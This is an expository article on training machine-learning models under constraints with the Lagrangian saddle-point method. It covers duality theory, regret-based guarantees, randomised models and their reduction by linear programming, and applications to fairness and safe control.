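# Training models under constraints as a two-player game: the Lagrangian saddle-point method and its limits

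## The constrained problem and the two-player game

The Lagrangian saddle-point method trains a machine-learning model to do a task well while keeping one or more other measured quantities within fixed limits. Ordinary training lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model does its task. Many applications also have requirements that the loss doesn't measure. A bank may want a classifier that predicts defaults accurately and also approves applicants from two groups at similar rates. An engineer may want a robot that walks fast but averages at most 25 unsafe events, such as collisions, per episode. The method treats such a problem as a game between two players. One player chooses the model, and the other sets a penalty weight for each requirement and raises it for as long as the model breaks that requirement.

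Mathematicians and economists worked out most of the theory in the middle of the twentieth century, for problems much better behaved than training a neural network. The method has still spread to deep learning, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, call it a dominant method for constrained problems there. Its uses include fairness, safety and sparsity (a limit on how many of a network's weights may differ from zero). Software libraries support it in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural network toolkits.

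### Requirements as inequalities

A constrained problem has an objective, which should be as small as possible, and one or more constraint functions, none of which may rise above zero:

$$\min_{\theta}\; g_0(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\theta) \le 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, and $m$ is the number of constraints. A single subtraction puts a requirement into this form. If $C(\theta)$ is the robot's average cost per episode, the constraint function is $C(\theta) - 25$, and the threshold of 25 is the constraint level. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) starts from a version of the 80% rule for fairness, which requires that at least 80% of a classifier's positive predictions be for members of a minority group. If $P(\theta)$ is the number of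 positive predictions and $P_{\min}(\theta)$ is the number for the minority group, the constraint function is $0.8\,P(\theta) - P_{\min}(\theta)$.

A model is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. An infeasible model is not a solution, however low its objective. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) distinguishes this problem from multi-objective optimisation because a constraint only has to be satisfied, and reducing the constraint function further does not count as an improvement.

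### The Lagrangian as a game

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraints in one function,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = g_0(\theta) + \lambda_1 g_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_m g_m(\theta), \qquad \lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m \ge 0,$$

where each weight $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The model player picks $\theta$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ small. The multiplier player picks $\lambda$ to make it large. The game is zero-sum, since whatever one player gains the other loses.

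Suppose that the multiplier player moves second, after seeing the model, and may set prices as high as it likes. A robot with an average cost of 27 has a constraint function of 2, so a price of 1,000 adds 2,000 to the Lagrangian, a price of a million adds two million, and there is no ceiling. Against a robot with an average cost of 23 the constraint function is −2. Any positive price now lowers the Lagrangian, and the best the multiplier player can do is charge nothing. The same reasoning covers any number of constraints, and the University of Washington's *Convex Optimization, Saddle Point Theory, and Lagrangian Duality* uses it to establish that

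$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = \begin{cases} g_0(\theta) & \text{if } \theta \text{ is feasible,}\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A model player who expects this reply will choose the feasible model with the lowest objective, if a feasible model exists. So the game in which the model player moves first is equivalent to the constrained problem. This argument holds for functions of any shape, so it applies to neural networks as well as parabolas.

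On its own, this only restates the constrained problem. The function the model player must minimise jumps to infinity at the edge of the feasible set, which leaves a training algorithm no slope to follow there. Reversing the order of moves makes the problem easier to train on. Once the multiplier player has fixed the multipliers, the model player only has to minimise an ordinary weighted sum, which training algorithms do well. The main question in the theory is whether the reversal changes the answer.

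### An example worked to the end

Replace the neural network with a single number $x$, and minimise $x^2$ subject to $x \ge 1$. Without the constraint the answer would be $x = 0$. In standard form the constraint is $1 - x \le 0$, so

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda) = x^2 + \lambda(1 - x).$$

Let the multiplier player commit first to some price $\lambda$. The slope of the Lagrangian in $x$ is $2x - \lambda$, which vanishes at $x = \lambda/2$, and because the curve bends upwards this is the model player's best reply. Substituting it gives

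$$d(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^2}{4} + \lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{2} = \lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}.$$

This is the dual function, the lowest value of the Lagrangian that the model player can reach against a given price. A few prices:

| Price $\lambda$ | Reply $x=\lambda/2$ | Constraint $1-x$ | Objective $x^2$ | Dual function $d(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (violated) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (violated) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
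| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

When $\lambda = 1$, the model player minimizes the Lagrangian at $x = 1/2$, which violates the constraint by half a unit. When $\lambda = 3$, it moves past $x = 1$, worsening the objective for more slack than the constraint requires. The dual function reaches its maximum of 1 at $\lambda = 2$, where the model player chooses $x = 1$. This is also the solution to the original problem, since every number that is at least 1 has a square of at least 1.

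The pair $x = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ is a saddle point: neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. With $x$ fixed at 1, the Lagrangian equals 1 at every price, so the multiplier player has nothing to gain. With $\lambda$ fixed at 2, the Lagrangian is $(x-1)^2 + 1$, which is lowest at $x = 1$. The general definition is that $(\theta^*,\lambda^*)$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,\lambda) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,\lambda^*) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and all } \lambda \ge 0,$$

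and game theorists call such a pair a pure Nash equilibrium.

In this example, the multiplier is the rate at which the best objective falls as the constraint loosens. If the constraint becomes $x \ge 1 - u$ for a small $u$, the best objective becomes $(1-u)^2$, which falls at a rate of 2 as $u$ leaves zero, and 2 is the multiplier. Loosening the constraint by 0.01 lowers the objective by 0.0199. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, shows that the same relationship holds whenever the order of moves makes no difference and the best objective varies smoothly with the constraint level. If the robot's cost limit had a multiplier of 0.3 at such a solution, raising the limit from 25 to 26 could lower the best achievable loss by at most 0.3. An engineer can use the multipliers to see which requirement, if loosened slightly, would lower the loss most.

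A constraint has a multiplier of zero if removing it would not improve the solution. For example, if we change the constraint in the example to $x \ge -1$, the unconstrained solution $x = 0$ strictly satisfies it. The dual function becomes $-\lambda - \lambda^2/4$, which is largest over $\lambda \ge 0$ at $\lambda = 0$. This illustrates complementary slackness, which says that each product $\lambda_i g_i(\theta)$ is zero at a solution, so a multiplier can be positive only if the model meets its constraint exactly.

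### When the order of moves does not matter

In the example both orders of play lead to a value of 1. In general the multiplier player does no better by going first than by going second:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda).$$

This is weak duality. For a feasible model, every term $\lambda_i g_i(\theta)$ is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at most the objective, and minimising over all models cannot raise it. Every value of the dual function is therefore a lower bound on the best feasible objective. From the $\lambda = 1$ row of the table, we can conclude that no feasible $x$ has a square below 0.75 without solving the constrained problem.

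The duality gap is the difference between the best feasible objective and the highest such lower bound, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. Weak duality holds for every problem, as Boyd and Vandenberghe stress, while strong duality usually holds for convex ones. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A problem is convex if its objective and inequality constraint functions are convex and its equality constraints are linear.

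If a saddle point exists, its model solves the constrained problem, and this half of the theory does not require convexity. The left-hand inequality in the definition means that $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier player's best reply to $\theta^*$. The value is finite, so $\theta^*$ must be feasible. Because $\lambda^*$ is a best reply, every product $\lambda_i^* g_i(\theta^*)$ is zero, so $\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,\lambda^*) = g_0(\theta^*)$. By the right-hand inequality, $g_0(\theta^*) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda^*)$ for every model $\theta$. If $\theta$ is feasible, then $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda^*) \le g_0(\theta)$, so no feasible model has a lower value of $g_0$ than $\theta^*$.

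Proving that a saddle point exists is harder. By the minimax theorem, the two orders of play give the same value if the problem is convex and both players choose from convex sets that are closed and bounded. But the multiplier can be arbitrarily large, so its set is unbounded, and a saddle point may not exist even when the problem is convex. An example is minimising $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$. Both functions are convex, and the only feasible point is $x = 0$. For a multiplier $\lambda > 0$, the model player's best response is $x = -1/(2\lambda)$, which violates the constraint, and the dual function is $-1/(4\lambda)$. This approaches the correct value of zero as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it. The duality gap is zero, but no finite multiplier makes the model player satisfy the constraint, so there is no saddle point.

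Strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, excludes such cases. It requires some model $\theta'$ that satisfies every inequality constraint with room to spare. (Constraints that are linear in the parameters need no spare room.) For convex problems strict feasibility guarantees both a zero gap and a finite best price, and the saddle-point definition shows how large that price can be. Putting $\theta'$ into the right-hand inequality and rearranging gives, for each constraint,

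$$\lambda_i^* \le \frac{g_0(\theta') - g_0(\theta^*)}{-g_i(\theta')}.$$

In the $x^2$ example, the point $x = 2$ has a margin of 1 and an objective of 4, so the bound is $(4-1)/1 = 3$, while the true multiplier is 2. Because the bound divides by the margin, a small margin allows a very large multiplier. If the robot's cost limit is set at the lowest average cost any robot can reach, there is no margin, and the multipliers are likely to cause trouble.

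Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, and their Lagrangian may have no saddle point, as Cotter and colleagues show with a small two-dimensional example.

### Gradient descent-ascent

Computing the model player's exact reply to each price was easy for $x^2$. For a neural network it would mean a full training run per price. The basic algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, has each player take one small step instead:

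$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda\, g_i(\theta)\},$$
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \Big[\nabla g_0(\theta) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i \nabla g_i(\theta)\Big].$$

The symbol $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a function rises fastest, and $\eta_\lambda$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Multipliers usually start at zero. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $g_i(\theta)$, so each multiplier rises in proportion to the violation and falls in proportion to the slack. Taking the maximum with zero projects a negative multiplier to the nearest permitted value. Without this projection, a long period of slack would make the multiplier negative, and each unit of violation would then lower the Lagrangian, which the model player is minimizing.

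The model step takes far more computation than the multiplier step. It needs the gradient of a weighted sum, which takes one backward pass through the network (the computation that yields gradients), as in ordinary training. The multiplier step needs only the constraint values, which the training program has already computed to get that gradient. It takes $m$ additions and stores $m$ extra numbers, beside what may be billions of parameters. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien call the overhead negligible, which is fair when the constraint values themselves take little computation. But a requirement such as the 80% rule refers to the whole dataset, and Cotter and colleagues point out that checking it exactly can take a great deal of computation. The Lagrangian helps because it is a weighted sum. Where a constraint function is an average over the data, a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate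 of its term in the sum.

We can follow the algorithm by hand on the $x^2$ problem, starting from $x = 0$, $\lambda = 0$ with both step sizes set to one half. With this step size, the model step lands exactly on the best reply $\lambda/2$, and the multiplier follows the rule $\lambda \leftarrow 0.75\lambda + 0.5$. It runs through 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156, and its distance from 2 shrinks by a quarter each round. After twenty rounds, $\lambda$ is about 1.994 and $x$ is about 0.997. Because $\lambda$ climbs towards 2 from below, $x$ stays below 1, so stopping after any finite number of rounds returns a model that slightly violates the constraint.

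The step size matters even in this example. With a multiplier step of 4, the multiplier alternates forever between 4 and 0, and $x$ alternates between 2 and 0. Neither value of $x$ solves the problem, but their average, 1, does. This kind of oscillation is also a problem for the method in practice.

### From parlour games to fair classifiers

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on parlour games. When two players each choose from a finite list of strategies, there may be no pair of choices that both players would keep. Von Neumann let the players choose probabilities over their strategies instead, and showed that the order of moves then makes no difference to the expected payoff. In *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), Kjeldsen finds a "Sattelpunkt", or saddle point, in the proof but no sign of a link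 to systems of inequalities. Von Neumann first stated that link in print in 1937, in a paper on an expanding economy.

Kuhn and Tucker made the link to constrained optimisation around 1950. In *Nonlinear Programming*, they proved that a point solves a constrained concave maximisation problem (the mirror image of convex minimisation) exactly when it forms a saddle point of the Lagrangian with some set of non-negative multipliers. This extended Lagrange's technique from equations to inequalities. They noted that in the linear case the saddle point also solves a related two-person zero-sum game, and they interpreted the multipliers as prices of primary commodities used to make a desired one. William Karush had proved a similar theorem eleven years earlier in a master's thesis, but according to Kjeldsen it attracted so little interest in its own field that it stayed unpublished.

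Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz gave an algorithm for finding saddle points in a RAND Corporation paper of June 1951, *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*. Their *Gradient Methods for Constrained Maxima* (1957) explicitly sets up the constrained problem as a game between two players. The step-by-step version appeared in 1958, in the book they wrote with Hirofumi Uzawa. Uzawa's *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming* gives the update above, including the maximum with zero, with the signs reversed for maximisation. His convergence theorem assumes a strictly concave objective, concave constraints and strict feasibility. Under those conditions, for any target distance, however small, a small enough step size brings the two players within that distance of the set of saddle points and keeps them there.

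Uzawa also analysed a variant in which only the multipliers move in small steps and the other player chooses its best response each time, as in the table for $x^2$. He explained it as a market in which the multiplier is the "imputed price" of a factor of production and the other player chooses the most profitable level of output at current prices. The price should rise when demand for the factor exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand.

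Platt and Barr brought the method to neural networks in 1987, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*. They treated each multiplier as an additional neuron, and used gradient descent on the network's state but gradient ascent on the multipliers. Under suitable conditions, this makes constrained minima attract the process. Descending on both fails, because with the network held fixed the Lagrangian can fall without limit as a multiplier goes to infinity. Platt and Barr worked mainly with equality constraints, and converted inequalities into equalities with extra "slack" variables. They tested the method on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 120 cities, their tours were about 6% longer than those from simulated annealing, a standard randomised search. They also described how, when requirements contradict each other, as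 with $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ together, the state settles on a compromise while the multipliers go to infinity.

The method's use in machine learning today owes much to work on fair classification around 2018. Cotter and colleagues describe their Lagrangian algorithm as very similar to one that Agarwal and colleagues published that year for fair classifiers, and cite Kearns and colleagues as another recent example of the two-player approach. Fairness constraints are based on counts of decisions, and the classifiers of interest include neural networks, so the assumptions behind Uzawa's theorem no longer hold. Cotter, Agarwal and their colleagues therefore returned to randomisation, which von Neumann had used in 1928. In their methods, the two players play many rounds, which produces a probability distribution over the models from those rounds. The resulting randomised model draws a new model from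 this distribution for each prediction.

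## From low regret to a near-feasible model

In a long training run, neither player gives its exact best reply in every round, and with a neural network there may be no saddle point to converge to. The method's main guarantee therefore applies to the whole sequence of models produced during training. If each player does almost as well over the run as it would have done with its best fixed choice, a model drawn at random from the sequence will, on average, have a near-optimal objective and nearly satisfy every constraint.

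### What regret measures

Suppose that the game lasts $T$ rounds, with model $\theta^{(t)}$ and multipliers $\lambda^{(t)}$ in round $t$. A player's regret is how much worse it did over all rounds than with the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Per round, the model player's regret is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathcal L(\theta^{(t)},\lambda^{(t)})-\min_{\theta}\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda^{(t)}),$$

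and the multiplier player's regret is

$$\max_{\lambda}\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathcal L(\theta^{(t)},\lambda)-\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathcal L(\theta^{(t)},\lambda^{(t)}).$$

Suppose a model with one constraint violates it by 2 in round one and satisfies it with a slack of 1 in round two, while the multiplier is 0 in round one and 2 in round two. Over the two rounds, the multiplier player adds $0\times 2+2\times(-1)=-2$ to the Lagrangian. A fixed multiplier of 10 would have added $20-10=10$. If 10 is the largest multiplier allowed, the player's regret is $10-(-2)=12$, or 6 per round.

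Without a limit on the multipliers, this regret would be infinite, because a larger multiplier would always have added more. Cotter and colleagues therefore require the sum of the multipliers, written $\|\lambda\|$, to be at most a number $R$. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the multipliers to the nearest point that satisfies this limit.

### From regret to feasibility

Adding the two regrets cancels the payoff that the players actually received. If the regrets sum to at most $\varepsilon$, this leaves

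$$\max_{\lambda}\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathcal L(\theta^{(t)},\lambda)-\min_{\theta}\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda^{(t)})\le\varepsilon.$$

Let $\bar\theta$ be the randomised model that draws each of the $T$ models with probability $1/T$, and let $\bar\lambda$ be the average of the multipliers. The Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, so averaging it over the rounds gives the same result as inserting $\bar\lambda$ once. The condition becomes

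$$\mathbb E\,[\mathcal L(\bar\theta,\lambda)]-\mathcal L(\theta,\bar\lambda)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every model }\theta\text{ and every }\lambda\text{ within the cap,}$$

where $\mathbb E$ denotes the average over the random draw. The whole theorem follows from inserting well-chosen values of $\theta$ and $\lambda$ into this inequality.

For the objective, set $\lambda=0$ and let $\theta$ be the best feasible model $\theta^*$. The first term is then the expected objective of the randomised model. The second is at most $g_0(\theta^*)$, since the multipliers only subtract from the Lagrangian of a feasible model. Hence

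$$\mathbb E\,[g_0(\bar\theta)]\le g_0(\theta^*)+\varepsilon.$$

For the constraints, average the inequality over models $\theta$ drawn from $\bar\theta$ itself. The objective now appears in both terms and cancels, so only the constraint terms remain. Write $v$ for the largest expected constraint value, $\max_i\mathbb E[g_i(\bar\theta)]$, and suppose that it is positive. Let $\lambda$ put the whole cap $R$ on that constraint, which makes the first term $Rv$. The second term is at most $\|\bar\lambda\|v$, because no constraint has an expected value above $v$. So $(R-\|\bar\lambda\|)\,v\le\varepsilon$, or

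$$\max_i\,\mathbb E\,[g_i(\bar\theta)]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{R-\|\bar\lambda\|}.$$

If the model kept violating a constraint while the average multipliers were below the cap, a larger fixed multiplier would have given the multiplier player a higher payoff, so that player's regret would be large. When the average multipliers are at the cap, the bound gives no information because the player could not have raised them further.

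To rule that out, the theorem uses strict feasibility, which also limited the multipliers at a saddle point. Let $\gamma$ be the margin by which some model $\theta'$ satisfies every constraint, so that $g_i(\theta')\le-\gamma$ for each $i$. Let $B$ be the range of the objective, meaning the difference between its highest and lowest values over all models. Inserting $\theta'$ and $\lambda=0$ gives

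$$\mathbb E\,[g_0(\bar\theta)]-g_0(\theta')+\gamma\|\bar\lambda\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The two objective values differ by at most $B$, so

$$\|\bar\lambda\|\le\frac{\varepsilon+B}{\gamma}.$$

A designer who can estimate the margin and the range can therefore choose a high enough cap before training starts. None of these steps requires convexity, so they apply to neural networks and even to discontinuous constraints, provided that the players achieve low regret.

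### How many rounds the bound needs

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so $B=1$, and some model satisfies the constraint with a margin of $\gamma=0.1$. If the regrets sum to $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average multiplier is at most $1.01/0.1=10.1$. With a cap of $R=20$, the expected violation is at most $0.01/9.9$, or about 0.001. A cap of 10 would give no guarantee because it is below 10.1.

Reaching that regret takes many rounds. Assume for now that the model player gives an exact best reply in every round, so that its regret is at most zero and $\varepsilon$ comes entirely from the multiplier player. Compare the multiplier player with some fixed $\lambda$, and let $D_t$ be the squared distance between $\lambda^{(t)}$ and $\lambda$. Each round, the player adds $\eta$ times the list of constraint values, $g^{(t)}$, and then projects. Projecting onto the permitted set never takes the multipliers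 further from another permitted point, so

$$D_{t+1}\le D_t-2\eta\,g^{(t)}\!\cdot(\lambda-\lambda^{(t)})+\eta^2B_\Delta^2,$$

where $B_\Delta$ is the greatest length that the list of constraint values can have. The middle term contains exactly what the player lost in that round by not playing $\lambda$. Summing over all rounds, with the multipliers starting at zero, bounds the total regret by $R^2/(2\eta)+\eta TB_\Delta^2/2$. A large step size inflates the second part and a small one inflates the first. The best compromise makes the regret per round $RB_\Delta/\sqrt T$. Cotter and colleagues state the result with a slightly looser constant:

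$$\varepsilon=RB_\Delta\sqrt{\frac2T}.$$

With $R=20$, $B_\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this requires 8 million rounds. The tighter constant would halve that number. Because $T$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, loosening the target greatly reduces the number of rounds. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a cap of 21, the violation is at most 0.01 and the bound requires 88,200 rounds. These figures are for the worst possible sequence of models, and real runs may need far fewer rounds.

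### When one averaged model is enough

A randomised model is unnecessary when the problem is convex. The value of a convex function at an average of several points is never above the average of its values at those points, which is Jensen's inequality. Applied to the objective and to each constraint, it gives

$$g_i\!\left(\frac1T\sum_t\theta^{(t)}\right)\le\frac1T\sum_t g_i(\theta^{(t)}).$$

So a designer can average the parameters of all $T$ models into one ordinary model, which satisfies the same bounds. The averaged model may do much better than the random draw. In the badly tuned run on $x^2$ above, where $x$ alternated between 2 and 0, drawing one of the two values at random gives an expected objective of 2, while their average gives 1.

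Convexity also removes the need for exact best replies. Both players can take gradient steps computed from small random batches, and Cotter and colleagues prove a bound that again shrinks with $1/\sqrt T$ but has larger constants. Even if every length in the bound other than $R=20$ equals 1, reaching $\varepsilon=0.01$ with 95% confidence takes about a billion steps, although each step is now a single small-batch update instead of a full optimisation.

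A player's choice can sometimes be convex even when the game involves large models. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) freezes several trained language models and lets one player choose only a gate, which sets the weight each model receives on each text. The opposing player chooses the blend of data sources on which the combined model does worst. The set of gates is convex, and the paper proves that a linearised version of the game has a saddle point, so a single gate suffices. The proof allows the gate to take any weights on each text, but a neural network that computes those weights is again non-convex in its parameters.

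### Two models and no equilibrium

Averaging parameters has no such justification for neural networks, and a very small example shows why a single model may not be enough. Let the model player choose between just two models:

| Model | Loss | Constraint function | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (violated) | $\lambda$ |
| B | 1 | −1 (satisfied) | $1-\lambda$ |

The model player prefers A when the price is below 0.5 and B when it is above. If the model player chooses A, the multiplier player's best response is the highest price it can set, which makes the model player switch to B. If the model player chooses B, the best response is a price of zero, which makes it switch back to A. At least one player can always gain by changing its choice, so there is no pure equilibrium.

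If the model player commits first, it must choose B, the only feasible model, and the value is 1. If the multiplier player commits first, the model player's best reply yields the smaller of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The multiplier player therefore chooses $\lambda=0.5$, which gives a value of 0.5. The duality gap is 0.5.

If the model player instead chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected loss is $1-p$ and the expected constraint value is $2p-1$. The best choice that satisfies the constraint on average is then $p=0.5$, with an expected loss of 0.5. This closes the gap because both expectations are linear in $p$. Together with a multiplier of 0.5, this choice is an equilibrium, because the Lagrangian is 0.5 for both models and the multiplier player can't gain by changing the multiplier when the expected constraint value is zero.

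Repeated play finds this mixture without anyone computing it. In this run, the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 0.2, and the model player always gives an exact best response. The multiplier climbs through 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6 while the model player picks A three times. It then alternates between 0.6, where the model player picks B, and 0.4, where it picks A. After 100 rounds the model player has chosen A 51 times and B 49 times, so the randomised model has a loss of 0.49 and a violation of 0.02. With a cap of 2, the general bound would require about 21,000 rounds to guarantee such a small violation here. But the last model in the run is always plain A or plain B, however long training lasts.

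The same failure occurs in the two-dimensional example from Cotter and colleagues. The parameters are the points of a rectangle, three linear constraints define a triangle of feasible points inside it, and the objective is strictly concave, so it curves downwards in every direction. The Lagrangian only adds linear terms to the objective, so it is strictly concave too. The model player's best reply is therefore always at a corner of the rectangle, whatever the multipliers, and all four corners are infeasible.

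A one-dimensional version of the problem is to minimise $-x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, subject to $x\le0.5$ and $x\ge-0.5$. The best feasible objective is −0.25, at either limit. But whatever the multipliers, the Lagrangian is lowest at $x=1$ or $x=-1$, and each of these breaks one constraint by 0.5. A randomised model that draws each half the time has an average $x$ of zero, so it satisfies both constraints on average. Its expected objective is −1, which is better than any feasible point achieves, but every draw from it is infeasible.

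### The best-response oracle

For non-convex problems the guarantee requires a model player that can keep its regret low on a function with many separate valleys. Cotter and colleagues assume an oracle, a procedure that takes any set of multipliers and returns a model whose Lagrangian is within $\rho$ of the lowest possible value. The algorithm follows the variant that Uzawa analysed, in which only the multipliers move in small steps. It stores the oracle's reply in each round, and after $T$ rounds the stored models, with equal probabilities, form the randomised model. The oracle's error is simply added to the regret, so

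$$\varepsilon=\rho+RB_\Delta\sqrt{\frac2T}.$$

More rounds shrink only the second part. If each reply can be up to 0.05 worse than optimal, the guaranteed loss stays at least 0.05 above the best, however many rounds there are.

Deep networks do not meet this assumption, which the paper itself calls unrealistic. Training finds a model with a low loss but does not show how far that loss is above the global minimum, so $\rho$ is unknown. Using the oracle would also take too much computation, since the example above would require 8 million full training runs. In practice, Cotter and colleagues replace the oracle with stochastic gradient steps and save a snapshot of the model at intervals. They say that this has no guarantee on a non-convex problem, but that they hope the snapshots will include enough good models to combine.

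When training runs are short, it is practical to compute an approximate best reply in every round. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) used the scheme to learn policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, from recorded data. In each round, the algorithm trained a new policy against the current multipliers, and it stopped when the estimated gap between the two players' best values fell below a threshold. The multiplier player used multiplicative updates, for which the regret bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of constraints, whereas the bound for plain gradient steps grows with the square root of the number itself.

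They tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid with holes, where the limit on falling into a hole was 0.1, about three-quarters of the figure for the recorded behaviour. The randomised policy stayed within the limit, and its main cost approached that of a policy trained without the limit. This was a mild test because falling into a hole also ends the attempt to reach the goal, so the two aims hardly conflict. A test with a simulated racing car was harder because the limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane both work against driving fast. The randomised policy exceeded the braking limit for several early rounds and then satisfied both limits, at a main cost comparable with that of an unconstrained driver.

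### Shrinking the mixture to a few models

A randomised model made from thousands of networks would be very awkward to store and run. Cotter and colleagues show that $m+1$ models are enough for $m$ constraints, and that a standard calculation finds them. First, evaluate the objective and every constraint function for each of the $T$ stored models. Then choose new probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$ by solving

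$$\min_{p}\sum_t p_t\,g_0(\theta^{(t)})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t p_t\,g_i(\theta^{(t)})\le\varepsilon\;\text{ for each }i,\qquad p_t\ge0,\quad\sum_t p_t=1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for violations, which the designer sets to the violation bound from the theorem. Each network is now represented by a column of fixed numbers, and the objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which existing software solves reliably.

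At most $m+1$ models are needed because a linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible set. At a corner in $T$ dimensions, at least $T$ of the conditions hold with equality. One of these is the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and at most $m$ are constraints. The remaining equalities, at least $T-m-1$ of them, must come from the conditions $p_t\ge0$, so at least that many probabilities are zero and at most $m+1$ models remain. The original mixture, which gives all $T$ models equal probability, also satisfies the program, so the smaller mixture is at least as good.

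In the two-model game, given 51 copies of A, 49 of B and a tolerance of zero, the program returns an exactly equal mixture of A and B. When the models come from ordinary gradient steps and there is no theoretical tolerance, Cotter and colleagues propose searching for the smallest non-negative tolerance that some mixture can meet.

They tested the procedure on a problem that Chen and colleagues built in 2017 from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The problem uses four copies of the dataset, each corrupted differently, and the aim is to minimise the largest of the four losses. To write this as a constrained problem, they added a variable, $\xi$, and minimised it subject to each loss being at most $\xi$. The model was a network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. They trained it for 50,000 steps with no cap on the multipliers and saved a snapshot every 500 steps,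 which gave 100 candidates. The baseline was the same network trained on all four datasets pooled together. The table gives test error rates in per cent.

| Method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, random snapshot | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 2.52 |
| Baseline, final snapshot | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 1.75 |
| Lagrangian, random snapshot | 2.04 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Lagrangian, after the linear program | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

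The linear program could have used five models but put all the probability on one, so the result was an ordinary deterministic network. Its worst error was 1.67%, against 1.92% for the baseline's final snapshot. The full randomised model, at 2.15%, did worse than that snapshot, presumably because a uniform draw includes poorly trained networks from early in the run. Much of the improvement therefore came from selecting a good snapshot, and the baseline did not get the same selection. The chosen network's training errors were at most 0.01% on all four sets. A network that can fit every dataset almost perfectly faces little conflict between them, and where there is little conflict there is little for a mixture to gain. (How far this holds for flexible models in general is a question about the size of the duality gap.)

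### Feasible only on average

The theorem limits the expected value of each constraint function over the random draw, so the model that someone actually runs can still exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe events per episode, and one robot controller averages 10 while another averages 40. Drawing each with probability one half gives an expected value of 25, which satisfies the bound whether the draw happens once per episode or once per robot. If every robot draws a new controller for each episode, each robot will average 25 over its working life. But if the manufacturer makes one draw per robot at the factory, about half of the robots will average 40 for as long as they run.

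A limit on the average cost across draws only weakly limits individual draws. Since a cost cannot be negative, an average of 25 implies that at most half of the draws have an average cost of 50 or more, and at most a tenth have 250 or more. This may be enough for a requirement on a total or a rate, such as the share of loans that go to one group, but it is much weaker than what most people would understand by a safety limit on a machine. A designer who wants every draw to be feasible can discard the infeasible candidates and keep the best of the rest. In the two-model example, this means using B, with a loss of 1 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.5 equals the duality gap.

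A randomised classifier gives the least protection when someone can try again. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, describe a spam filter that stops an email 99% of the time and makes a new random choice for each copy. A spammer who sends 100 copies has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 300 copies the chance is 95%. They also report that practitioners find randomised classifiers hard to debug, test and visualise, and object to them on ethical grounds. The same applicant might be refused one day and approved the next. However, they note that people often accept a lottery as fair if they think its mechanism is fair, whatever their own result.

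### Making a randomised model deterministic

The simplest remedy is to pick one model from the mixture, as Le and colleagues suggest when a single policy is needed. With A and B, this means accepting either the full violation or the full loss. In fairness experiments, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta found that the best single model from a run violated the constraints much more than the randomised model did.

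As a second remedy, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) fixes the multipliers at their average and trains one more classifier against them, which may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the constraints. The size of the violation depends on the problem. At the equilibrium multiplier of 0.5, A and B have equal Lagrangians, so the extra training run could return A and violate the constraint by as much as A does.

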